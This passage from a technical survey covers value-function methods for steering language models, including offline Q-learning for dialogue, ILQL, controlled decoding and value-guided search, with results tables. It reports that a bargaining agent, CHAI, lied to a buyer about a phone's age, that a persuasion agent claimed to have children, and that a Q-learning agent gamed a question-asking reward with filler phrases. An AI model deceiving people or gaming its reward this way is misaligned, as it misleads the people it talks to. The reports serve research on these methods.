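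A policy that practises in live conversations corrects an overestimated move by trying it, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate, but a policy trained only on logs cannot do this. The inflated value also becomes part of the training target for the previous move, so the error spreads backwards through the conversation. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded a plain Q-learning agent for asking questions, it filled its messages with phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

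### Laughter, sentiment and sale prices

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues first circulated a method for learning from people's reactions in ordinary chat. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 45,179 usable pairs of user messages and replies. Users could vote on replies but seldom did, so the researchers computed 30 automatic signals and kept eight that were higher for replies with positive votes. The eight included laughter and positive sentiment in the user's next message.

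They used two protections against inflated values. One was a KL penalty that kept the policy close to a model trained on ordinary dialogue. The other was to run the value network several times with different parts randomly switched off, and to use the lowest estimate. Eighty paid workers then talked to the resulting chatbots and rated them on five scales from 1 to 7:

| Training | Total rating, out of 35 | Diversity | Positive reactions from users (standardised) |
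|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| An earlier offline method | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| The same with a softened maximum | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The KL penalty made Q-learning much better. The penalised chatbots drew more laughter and positive sentiment than the likelihood model, but people still rated them lower overall. They repeated themselves, and Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small data set confined the chatbots to a few topics that had earned high rewards. When Jaques and colleagues trained separate chatbots on single rewards, the one rewarded for avoiding repetition got the highest total, 15.48.

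Bargaining has a clearer outcome. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trains a seller on the Craigslist conversations that He and colleagues collected. The reward is 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, with a penalty of 20 for a rejected offer. At each turn, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generates five messages, which the program combines with five possible prices. A small value network scores the 25 combinations, and the program favours high-scoring ones. During training, the maximum in the Q-learning target also covers only messages that GPT-2 generated, so the value network never has to score arbitrary strings.

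Against five simulated buyers, the best version of CHAI made a sale in 88.7 per cent of conversations and earned 67 per cent of the list price on average, counting conversations without a sale as zero. The same language model without the value network made a sale in 32.9 per cent of conversations and earned 21 per cent of the list price. The strongest label-based agent from He and colleagues earned about as much as CHAI, 66 per cent, but needed hand-designed categories of messages.

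In a study with 16 people, CHAI scored 3.47 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.50 for the plain language model. Those ratings don't measure the prices the agents got. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward encourages CHAI to be truthful. In a conversation they print, CHAI tells a buyer that it has used a phone for "just a month", a detail that is not in the advertisement.

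### Implicit language Q-learning

CHAI has to write complete messages before it can score them. Snell and colleagues designed implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) to choose one token at a time instead. The state $h$ is the whole conversation so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. Choosing an ordinary token adds it to the text. A special end-of-turn token passes the turn to the other speaker, whose reply becomes part of the next state, $h'$.

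The method trains two predictors together. $Q(h,a)$ is the value of choosing token $a$, and $V(h)$ is the value of the conversation before the choice. Their losses are

$$L_Q = \big(r + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a)\big)^2$$

$$L_V = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = \hat{Q}(h,a) - V(h)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the value network. The term $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Training computes both losses only for tokens that occur in the logs, so the method never asks for the value of an unseen token when it sets a target.

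The second loss is called expectile regression. With $\tau = 0.5$, it weights errors in both directions equally, and $V$ settles at the average value of the recorded tokens. With $\tau = 0.9$, it weights an error nine times as heavily when $V$ is too low as it does an error of the same size when $V$ is too high, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best recorded tokens. If half the recorded tokens are worth 0 and half are worth 10, $V$ is 5 with $\tau = 0.5$ and 9 with $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the maximum value among the recorded tokens.

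As in the opening section, the two speakers need different kinds of average. The squared error in $L_Q$ takes an ordinary average over the other person's replies, while the expectile in $L_V$ gives more weight to the policy's best tokens.

Unseen tokens can still cause trouble during decoding, because a language model gives every token some probability and $Q$ may be badly wrong for the rare ones. Snell and colleagues therefore add a conservatism term:

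$$-\alpha \log \frac{e^{Q(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h,a')}}$$

This is the maximum-likelihood loss with values in place of the model's scores. It raises the value of the recorded token relative to every other token, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

To generate text, the decoder scores each token by

$$\log p(a \mid h) + \beta\,\big(Q(h,a) - V(h)\big)$$

where $p$ is a model trained by likelihood on the same logs. $V(h)$ is the same for every token, so subtracting it doesn't affect the choice. The rule is therefore almost the same as in Li and colleagues' 2017 decoder, with $\beta$ as the weight of the predicted outcome.

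### One step of improvement or several

The 2017 $Q$ predicted the outcome if the usual writer finished the text, so choosing tokens by it gave only one step of improvement. ILQL updates its values repeatedly, and each round accounts for the improved choices later in the text.

Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews. Most reviews that open with "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most enthusiastic ones open that way too. Suppose that the logs contain these reviews, with invented scores for positive sentiment:

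| Opening | Continuation | Share of reviews with this opening | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was | fairly good | 100% | 5 |
| The movie wasn't | worth watching | 90% | 1 |
| The movie wasn't | just good, it was superb | 10% | 10 |

A decoder that picks the token with the highest value has to choose between "was" and "wasn't". Its choice depends on how it values the continuations:

| Method | Value of "was" | Value of "wasn't" | Choice | Score of the finished review |
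|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over past reviews ($\tau = 0.5$) | 5 | 1.9 | was | 5 |
| Expectile with $\tau = 0.7$ | 5 | 2.9 | was | 5 |
| Expectile with $\tau = 0.9$ | 5 | 5.5 | wasn't | 10 |
| Best recorded continuation | 5 | 10 | wasn't | 10 |

The average of 1.9 is accurate for past writers but too low for the decoder, which would choose "just" if it reached "wasn't". Repeated updates correct this, working backwards from the end of the text. First, $Q$ for "just" moves towards the score of 10 that follows it. This raises $V$ for the text "The movie wasn't", and the higher value becomes the target for the token "wasn't" in the next round.

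The same process can combine the good parts of different conversations. Suppose one seller in the logs built up trust and then asked for too much, while another started badly but made a well-judged final offer. Repeated updates can train the network to build trust and then make that offer, even if no seller in the logs did both. This works only if the network treats the two conversations as having reached similar points.

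The third row of the table shows how the method depends on $\tau$. If only 5 per cent of the "wasn't" reviews were enthusiastic, the expectile with $\tau = 0.9$ would give 3.9, and the decoder would choose "was" again. Raising $\tau$ helps the method find rare successes, but the value then depends on fewer examples and is more sensitive to errors in $Q$.

### Wordle, picture questions and Reddit comments

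Snell and colleagues built a version of this trap in Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. In 9 per cent of their artificial games, the player used a strong strategy throughout. In 45.5 per cent, it opened the same way but then spent its remaining turns repeating its first two words. In the rest, it played moderately well. Only about one in six games with the strong opening continued well. ILQL usually assigned a higher value to the strong opening than to the moderate one, while the single-step method usually did the reverse.

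They also tested the methods on more natural data:

- For Wordle, they took 214,930 results that people had posted on Twitter. The posts show only the coloured feedback, so the researchers filled in words that fitted it. Each wrong guess costs 1 point.
- In the picture task, the agent asks questions about a hidden image and loses 1 point per turn until another model can identify the image well enough from the dialogue. One variant takes off 2 more points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no", and another penalises a wider range of uninformative answers.
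- The Reddit agents learned from 4 million comments. One reward was 0 for a harmless comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one, according to an automatic filter. The other was 10 for a comment with positive votes and 0 otherwise, and a trained classifier predicted the votes in testing.

Higher scores are better throughout:

| Task | Likelihood training | Filtered fine-tuning | Single-step | ILQL |
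|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle, human games | −2.61 | −2.38 | −2.23 | −2.13 |
| Picture questions | −5.25 | −5.07 | −5.14 | −5.21 |
| With yes/no penalty | −10.85 | −7.48 | −5.91 | −5.57 |
| With wider penalty | −15.16 | −9.13 | −7.63 | −6.57 |
| Reddit, toxicity | −3.51 | −0.74 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reddit, votes | 4.87 | 7.06 | 6.23 | 9.83 |

Learning from rewards made a large difference when the recorded conversations scored poorly under the new reward. People in the picture data had asked many yes/no questions, so imitating them worked badly once the reward penalised such questions. Under the original reward, the human questions were already close to the best available, and ILQL did no better than filtered fine-tuning.

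A single step of improvement was enough for most of the gain. The single-step method achieved 94 per cent of ILQL's improvement over likelihood training with the yes/no penalty, and 79 per cent in Wordle. The comparison slightly favours ILQL, because its reported results on these tasks are the best of twelve combinations of settings, compared with the best of three for the single-step method. ILQL's clearest advantage is in Reddit votes. It used $\tau = 0.6$ there, close to the single-step value of 0.5, although a small difference at each token can add up over a whole comment.

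The toxicity results show a weakness of filtered fine-tuning, which is that a model trained only on harmless comments never learns what to avoid. To test this, Snell and colleagues randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as either harmless or highly toxic. Filtered fine-tuning then copied some of the mislabelled comments, and its score fell from −0.74 to −1.61. Both value-based methods stayed at 0.0 because they averaged the conflicting labels. But the agents trained on votes scored −5.00 for toxicity.

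Strong guidance also made the comments more alike. Human judges compared sets of five comments and found the $\beta = 4$ set more diverse than the $\beta = 32$ set in 282 of 289 cases.

All of these systems used GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. ILQL needed three such networks in training and two in use, and took about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning. In use, it was faster than methods that score whole messages. On the yes/no task, CHAI's method matched ILQL's score but took 12 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5 for ILQL.

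### Better at puzzles than at conversation

*LMRL Gym* (2023) compares ILQL with a single-step method on a wider set of tasks. The single-step method predicts the total future reward at every token directly from the logs. The benchmark scales the scores so that 50 is the average in the logs and 100 is the best possible:

| Task | Filtered fine-tuning | Single-step | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
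| Finding the way through rooms | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guessing a person's home city | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Selling a car | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

ILQL was clearly better in the maze and the rooms, where joining parts of different routes is useful and the text is simple. It did worse in all three conversational tasks, and when selling cars it scored below the average conversation in the logs. *LMRL Gym* suggests that learning one prediction from another is harder to scale up when the language is complex. A method that predicts recorded results directly has a less ambitious target, but its errors do not feed into later targets.

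This comparison doesn't show whether the same holds for larger models, since the largest model trained had 1.5 billion parameters. The recorded conversations were also between language models. GPT-4, with a few examples in its prompt and no training on the task, scored higher than every method at Twenty Questions (95.7) and guessing the city (92.3), but not at selling cars (53.5).

### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

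A method that learns from recorded conversations can only combine good moves that appear in them. This is a serious problem for tasks such as persuasion, where most people are not very successful. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, add the missing moves by rewriting old conversations, since it is easier to see what someone should have said after reading how the other person reacted.

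Their persuasion data consisted of 1,017 human conversations in which one person asked another to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a finished conversation and suggests a better message at some point in it.
2. A second model, trained on the original conversations, writes a new continuation from there for both speakers.
3. A language model estimates the donation, using examples from the original data as a guide.
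4. ILQL trains on the old and new conversations together, which make up five times the original amount.

Ready-made language models were too agreeable to simulate donors in the second step. Even after training on human conversations, the simulated donors tended towards average behaviour, so the researchers trained another model on the least successful quarter of the data to simulate difficult donors.

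The trained agents used LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues tested them with 15 people and in 400 conversations per agent with donors played by GPT-3.5:

| Agent | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning on human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Filtered fine-tuning including rewritten conversations | $0.35 | $0.51 |
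| GPT-3.5 with a prompt listing strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| ILQL on wholly invented conversations | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| ILQL including rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

In simulation, rewriting real conversations worked better than inventing new ones, and ILQL worked better than imitation on the rewritten data. In tests with people, the method's lead over the best alternatives shrank to 5 or 6 cents. If each person talked to each agent three times, the standard error of the top average is about 11 cents, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

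Rewriting the conversations also reintroduces a simulator, which learning from logs was supposed to avoid, because a language model predicts how each conversation would have continued and what the person would have donated. The agent also learned to say some false things. It told a donor who was worried about their own family, "I have children of my own and it pains me to see them ..."

### Values for larger models

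By 2025 the strongest language models were available only as online services, so outside researchers could not add a value network to the models' internal layers. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) trained a small separate network and passed its predictions to GPT-4 as text. The network learns from logs with the same two losses as ILQL, but it scores a proposed plan instead of a token, by predicting how likely the plan is to lead to a particular future.

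At each turn, GPT-4 proposes a plan, such as describing the charity's achievements. A language model then generates two good and two bad possible outcomes, and the network estimates the probability of each. In one printed example, it estimates a 0.58 probability that the donor will remain unconvinced. GPT-4 uses the estimates to revise its plan, in this case to address the donor's doubts about how charities spend money.

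The training logs were 2,500 simulated conversations with an average donation of only $0.21. These are the results with simulated sceptical donors:

| Method | Average donation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained by offline reinforcement learning | $0.31 |
| GPT-4 with a reasoning prompt | $0.54 |
| GPT-4 with a single predicted chance of success | $0.53 |
| GPT-4 choosing among five plans instead of revising one | $0.61 |
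| GPT-4 searching through 30 simulated futures | $0.78 |
| GPT-4 revising its plan with predicted outcomes | $0.87 |

The single prediction of success, the kind of value that most guided decoders use, did not help. GPT-4 apparently could not improve its plan without information about what might go wrong. The poor result for GPT-2 is weak evidence about offline reinforcement learning, since GPT-2 is a far weaker model and often wrote irrelevant replies. GPT-3.5 both simulated the donor in the test and generated the training conversations, so the network's predictions may be less accurate for people.

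Other recent work keeps the learning rule but applies it to units larger than a single token. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies ILQL's two losses to whole utterances. *DiPS* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning to choose which of several persuasion policies an agent follows at each turn as it tries to convince people to leave the area of a fire. In 2022, Snell and colleagues had found token-level learning better. An utterance-level version of their method scored −5.89 on the yes/no task, compared with −5.57 for the token-level version, and took four times as long. But their small model needed guidance at every word, whereas larger models can usually turn a good plan into good sentences by themselves.

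Some projects use the learned values to train the language model itself. *YIELD* (2026) trains agents that draw information out of people, and gives more weight to recorded utterances that led to better results than the value function predicted. Snell and colleagues had earlier tried this kind of training with their own values and reached −5.96 on the yes/no task, not far behind guided decoding, but the results varied about six times as much across combinations of settings. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) drops the value function and weights each conversation by its reward. It reports large gains over standard fine-tuning methods in question answering where the agent can ask for clarification.

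Q-functions still assign unfamiliar tokens inflated values, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls "delusional". To counter this, *Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents* (2026), which trains agents to ask questions in legal settings, penalises the highest value in each state and adds a correction for the actions in the logs.

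A larger value network cannot replace missing data, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out for robots that learn from recorded actions. Many newer dialogue projects generate varied data. The reward-weighted method, for example, learned from conversations that a language model produced at different temperatures, so its logs contain a range of strategies but no record of how people responded to them.

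## Steering large language models with a value function

A value function for single replies can be trained without a record of past conversations, because the language model can write as many replies as the developer wants and a reward model can score them. Controlled Decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues published in 2023, trains a value function on such replies and uses it to guide a model whose weights stay fixed. They call the value function a prefix scorer because it scores the part of a reply written so far.

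### Training the prefix scorer

The simpler of Mudgal and colleagues' two training methods is the 2017 method with a reward model in place of BLEU. They call it CD-FUDGE, after an earlier system for controlling generated text. They prove that, under some technical conditions, it converges where training on the true average rewards would, provided that the base model wrote the replies used for training.

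The other method, CD-Q, computes its targets from the scorer's own predictions, $V_\theta$, one token ahead:

$$v_t = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, z)$$

CD-Q uses the real reward only at the end of the reply. Before that, its training target is the average of the scorer's predictions for every possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the next token is "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, and the scorer predicts 8 points after "yes" and 2 after "no", the target is 6.2. CD-FUDGE, by contrast, learns only from the token that occurred. CD-Q can train on replies from any source, as long as the base model is available to supply the probabilities. Its values are plain averages, unlike ILQL's.

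### Tokens or blocks

The scorer can guide each token, by multiplying its probability by $\exp(V/\beta)$, or whole blocks. In the blockwise version, the base model writes $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. If a single block covers the entire reply, this is best-of-N.

Choosing block by block takes fewer samples than choosing among complete replies. Suppose that a reply has three blocks, that each sampled block has a 1 in 4 chance of being good, and that the scorer always ranks good blocks above bad ones. With four samples per block, the blockwise decoder produces three good blocks 32 per cent of the time. A complete reply sampled in one go has a 1 in 64 chance of containing three good blocks, so best-of-N needs about 24 replies to do as well. The blockwise decoder can also show the user the first block as soon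 as it is chosen, while best-of-N has to finish every reply before it can show anything.

Each choice moves the output further from the base model. The opening section's bound on the KL divergence, $\log K - (K-1)/K$, applies to each block. With six samples per block, the bound is 0.96 per block, or 2.9 over three blocks, about the same as for best-of-50.

### Reward gained and distance moved

Mudgal and colleagues used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the generator and as the starting point for the scorer. They compared methods by the reward each gained at a given KL divergence. Three of these methods, PPO, DPO and IPO, change the generator's weights. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while DPO and IPO train a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

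The first test used the length of a reply as the outcome. Blockwise CD-Q with six samples per block matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. Best-of-N and token-by-token guidance both had a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than PPO. Blockwise CD-FUDGE worked badly, probably because its length predictions were much noisier.

Predicting human preferences was harder. For helpful and harmless dialogue, a larger PaLM 2 model judged replies against those of the base model. Guiding single tokens barely helped, while guiding blocks of tokens gave far better results than PPO or IPO but did not match best-of-N. Blockwise CD-Q also beat IPO at summarising Reddit posts but again fell short of best-of-N.

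The scorers' accuracy suggests a reason. On pairs of dialogue replies that people had compared, the full reward model matched the human choice 70.9 per cent of the time and the two prefix scorers about 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. These replies were complete, so the prefix scorers were less accurate even when they didn't have to predict the rest of the text. Best-of-N uses the full reward model and applies it only to complete replies.

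In the dialogue test, longer blocks gave better trade-offs, up to 32 tokens, the longest Mudgal and colleagues tried. They expected that with much longer blocks, the method would no longer be more efficient than best-of-N.

### Judging half a reply

A developer could skip the prefix scorer and apply an ordinary reward model to partial text, as a 2024 method called ARGS does. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, explain why this is unreliable. A reward model usually learns from pairs of finished replies, one of which people preferred. Its training loss is

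$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^{\text{win}}) - r(y^{\text{lose}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss depends only on complete replies, so nothing in training determines the score of half a sentence. "Cheating in an exam is easy" looks like the start of bad advice, but the next words could be "for teachers to detect".

Training on partial replies with the same labels creates a different problem, because the score of an opening then depends on how often each continuation occurs in the data. Suppose three replies begin with the same words. One is the best reply of all and beats a rival that begins differently, but the other two lose to that rival. The shared opening has won only one comparison in three, so the model scores it below the rival's opening, even though the best reply begins with it.

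Rashid and colleagues make a similar objection to Controlled Decoding. In their example, one opening leads to a reply worth either 6 or −6 points, each with probability 0.5 under the base model. Another opening always leads to a reply worth 4 points. The plain averages are 0 and 4, so the scorer ranks the second opening higher and misses the best reply, as in the film-review example.

They conclude that a value should equal the best reward any continuation can reach, regardless of the base model. That goes too far for a decoder that has to stay close to the base model, because a continuation worth 6 points is of little use if the model would write it once in a million attempts. The exponential average from the opening section lies between the two positions. With $\beta = 1$, the first opening has a value of 5.3, and the average ranks that opening first whenever $\beta$ is below about 3.

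FaRMA trains its scorer to move the value of a partial text towards the highest value it could have after one more token, and alternates this with the usual training on pairs of finished replies. With unlimited data, it provably never scores an opening of the best reply below any other opening. With limited data, taking the maximum can select overestimated tokens, as in Q-learning. FaRMA is faster than earlier methods because one run of its network scores every token in the vocabulary, whereas they ran the scorer once for each candidate token.

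These are the results for 100 summaries of Reddit posts, which a separate reward model scored. The generator was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Average reward | Time to generate, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 |
| Ordinary reward model on partial text (ARGS) | 1.46 | 32 |
| Reward model trained on labelled partial text | 1.56 | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding, token by token | 1.15 | 29 |
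| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 |

The standard errors are between 0.14 and 0.19, so the test doesn't distinguish FaRMA from the two retrained models, or the three older guidance methods from one another. The results therefore don't show that ARGS's unreliable scores worked worse in practice than Controlled Decoding's averages.

### Training on guided replies

Guiding the decoder with a value function also moves the text towards replies that the base model rarely writes. A value function trained on the base model's replies has seen little data there, which is another weakness. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with iterative value refinement. The method samples four replies per prompt from the base model, scores them and trains a value function on them. It then uses that function to guide the model, collects four new replies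 per prompt, and trains again on those.

In the second round, the value function is trained on replies finished by a guided decoder, so its values are closer to those the decoder needs. This can correct the value of the undervalued opening in Rashid and colleagues' example, but only if the first guided decoder still samples that opening. If the base model is equally likely to use either opening, a decoder with $\beta = 1$ and values of 0 for the undervalued opening and 4 for the other samples the undervalued one in only 1.8 per cent of replies.

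On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, Liu and colleagues guided a Llama model of 8 billion parameters with a value function of 1 billion. GPT-4 compared the results with the base model's replies:

| Method | Preferred to the base model | Training computation per batch, in units of $10^{15}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 64.9% | 0.25 |
| VAS, another value function trained on base-model replies | 68.5% | 0.25 |
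| IPO | 66.6% | 4 |
| DPO | 72.5% | 4 |
| Iterative value refinement | 77.5% | 2 |

The test used 300 dialogues, so each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the lead over DPO is suggestive at best. The lead over the two value functions trained only on base-model replies is clearer.

The second round helped more in dialogue than in summarisation. In dialogue, with blockwise search, the average reward was about 2.7 for the older value functions, 2.8 with four samples per prompt, and 3.1 after the second round. In summarisation, the second round raised the average reward only from 4.25 to 4.3. A third round of dialogue training added little.

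An experiment on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers) also suggests that the variety of the training data matters. Liu and colleagues trained one value function on replies from a safety-trained model and another on replies from an "uncensored" version. The uncensored model gave safe answers to 65.3 per cent of the prompts by itself, 81.0 per cent with the first value function and 86.2 per cent with the second. The second also worked better on the safety-trained model. Liu and colleagues suspect that it learned more because the uncensored model's replies were more varied.

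### How small errors grow

Even a fairly accurate value function can go wrong over a long text, because the decoder uses it at every token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* demonstrates this with an artificial language of three tokens, a, b and c. The base model picks each with equal probability, and a text succeeds if it contains no c. The correct guided decoder therefore never picks c and chooses between a and b with equal probability.

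Now suppose that the value function overestimates every text ending in a by 10 per cent. The decoder picks a with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 0.524, instead of 0.5. For one token the difference is negligible. But a text made of 100 a's becomes $(0.524/0.5)^{100}$, or about 105, times as probable as it should be. The distance between the decoder's distribution over whole texts and the correct one grows as follows. The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common:

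| Length in tokens | Distance from the correct distribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

With an error of $\varepsilon$ at each step and a length of $H$ tokens, the distance grows roughly as $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it approaches 1. Keeping the distance constant for a text 100 times as long therefore requires a value function 10 times as accurate.

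Every text in this example still succeeds, so the errors distort only which successful texts appear. In the paper's other example, the errors lower the reward. Each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the value function always ignores the latest token. It therefore gives both options the same value at every step and has no effect on the choice. The decoder's average reward is 0.5, while the best policy for the paper's KL penalty averages 0.73.

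The errors don't arise with correct values, because the value of a text then equals the average value of its possible next steps. Each step multiplies the text's probability by the new value divided by the old one, so the intermediate values cancel in the product over all steps. A network that estimates each value separately doesn't satisfy the averaging condition exactly, so each step leaves a small error factor, and these factors multiply.

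Blockwise decoding reduces the number of decisions. With the same 10 per cent error for each decision, a text made in 10 decisions is 0.06 from the correct distribution, compared with 0.55 for a text made in 1,000. However, the model has to write several versions of each block.

### Going back to delete

The remedy in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* is to let the decoder delete tokens as well as add them. The algorithm, VGB, moves at random between a partial text $s$ and its neighbours, with these weights:

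- Adding token $a$ has weight $p(a \mid s)\,\hat{V}(s,a)$.
- Deleting the last token has weight $\hat{V}(s)$.

Here $\hat{V}$ estimates the factor by which guidance should multiply a token's probability, so with a KL penalty it is $\exp(Q/\beta)$. The algorithm also stays where it is half the time so that the random walk converges.

If $\hat{V}$ is twice as high as it should be for some partial text, the decoder moves to that text too readily, but the weight for leaving it by deletion also doubles, so the two effects balance. In the long run, the decoder reaches each finished text with a probability proportional to $p(y)\,\hat{V}(y)$. If the final score is exact, as when a program can check the answer, this is the correct distribution even if $\hat{V}$ is wrong for partial texts.

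Those errors still affect how long the process takes. If the estimates stay within a constant factor of the true values, the number of steps in one run grows roughly as $H^2$. The run can still end on an unfinished text and have to start again, which raises the total to about $H^3$, but according to the paper, a simple change brings it back to $H^2$. For 1,000 tokens, $H^2$ is a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary decoding.

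The experiments are therefore small. One used a model trained to complete 32-token strings of brackets. With the same number of queries to that model, no tested setting of blockwise best-of-N beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for Python functions. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than token-by-token guidance did (an error of 70 compared with 92), and the two were about equal on the other measures.

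*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protection when the outcome is whether a reply is safe. The decoder removes tokens whose predicted chance of a safe ending is below a threshold $c$ and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the rest. An error in that prediction then matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. With exponential guidance, an error of up to $\eta$ in the value can shift the next-token distribution by as much as $\tanh(\eta/2\beta)$, which is 0.24 for an error of 0.05 and $1/\beta = 10$.

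The threshold also limits unnecessary interference over the entire reply, however long it is. If the base model answers every prompt safely with probability $p$ and the values are correct, the filter alters at most a share

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

of the replies that would have been safe anyway. For $p = 0.9$ this is 2.8 per cent with a threshold of 0.2 and 11 per cent with a threshold of 0.5. Since learned values break the guarantee, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold with a separate collection of safe replies.

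### Value-Guided Search

Models that reason step by step can write more than 10,000 tokens before they answer, so the growth of errors matters most for them. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters for such texts. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they collected 14 attempts from DeepSeek models of four sizes and cut each attempt at four random points. The smallest model completed the solution from each cut, and a program checked the answer. After removing problems the model never solved, they had 2.5 million completions. The value model learned to predict whether a completion would be correct, incorrect or unfinished, and the predicted probability of "correct" is the value.

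The search extends each partial solution with two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens and keeps the better one. The final answer is decided by a vote in which each completed solution counts in proportion to its value. The researchers tested blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on one competition, and 4,096 worked best. Smaller blocks gave lower accuracy, even though the value model was applied more often.

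The main test was 120 problems from four American school competitions, with a budget equivalent to 256 complete solutions per problem for the smallest generator:

| Generator | Budget | Majority vote | Value-Guided Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

More than half of the gain for the smallest model came from scoring finished solutions. Voting on 256 independent solutions, weighted by the same value model, reached 43.2 per cent without any search, so guidance during generation added 2.5 points. The largest generator gained little overall, and its score on one of the competitions, the 2025 AIME, fell from 67.0 to 59.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model's reasoning differs too much from the completions in the value model's training data, which all came from the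 smallest model. They recommend training a new value model for stronger generators.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Value-Guided Search discards the worse block every time, even if the difference in value is tiny. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps a set of partial texts with weights and tries to make the whole set follow the reward-adjusted distribution. The version that Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, developed uses 16 texts and no trained value function. It repeats these steps:

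1. The model extends every text by a block, 512 tokens for mathematics and 64 for code.
2. The program multiplies each text's weight by a reward for the new block.
3. If a few texts hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of 16 in proportion to the weights. Promising texts are copied and weak ones disappear. The trigger is the quantity $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is 16 for equal weights and 1 if a single text has all the weight.
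4. For copies that still have a low reward, the model proposes a different last block. It writes two continuations of the old version and two of the new one, and the program uses their rewards to decide whether to accept the change.

The last step looks ahead using rollouts, as in the 2017 negotiation program, but the program uses it only for copied texts with low rewards. The method also sharpens the base model's probabilities, which can improve reasoning even without a reward.

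On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the reward came from a model trained to judge steps of reasoning. The last row is for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 49.6% | 36.2% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo without step 4 | 71.0% | 75.6% | 51.6% |
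| Sequential Monte Carlo with step 4 | 79.0% | 78.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 78.5% | 49.2% |

Decoding outperformed reinforcement learning on two of the three models and matched it on the third, but it generated many more tokens per problem and used a separate reward model.

The paper's largest gains are in programming, but they are harder to interpret. On the HumanEval set of Python tasks, Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.9 per cent with ordinary sampling, 56.1 per cent after GRPO and 87.8 per cent with the full method. The reward for code came from running unit tests, and passing unit tests was also the measure of success, while the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. The version without step 4 is a fairer comparison because it used the same reward, and it solved 78.7 per cent.

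When tested with different budgets on 82 of the tasks, the full method rose to 94 per cent at about 144,000 tokens per task, while best-of-N levelled off at 73 per cent. That version of best-of-N chose the most probable program and ignored the unit tests, so the gap is partly due to the methods having different information.

### Decoding or retraining

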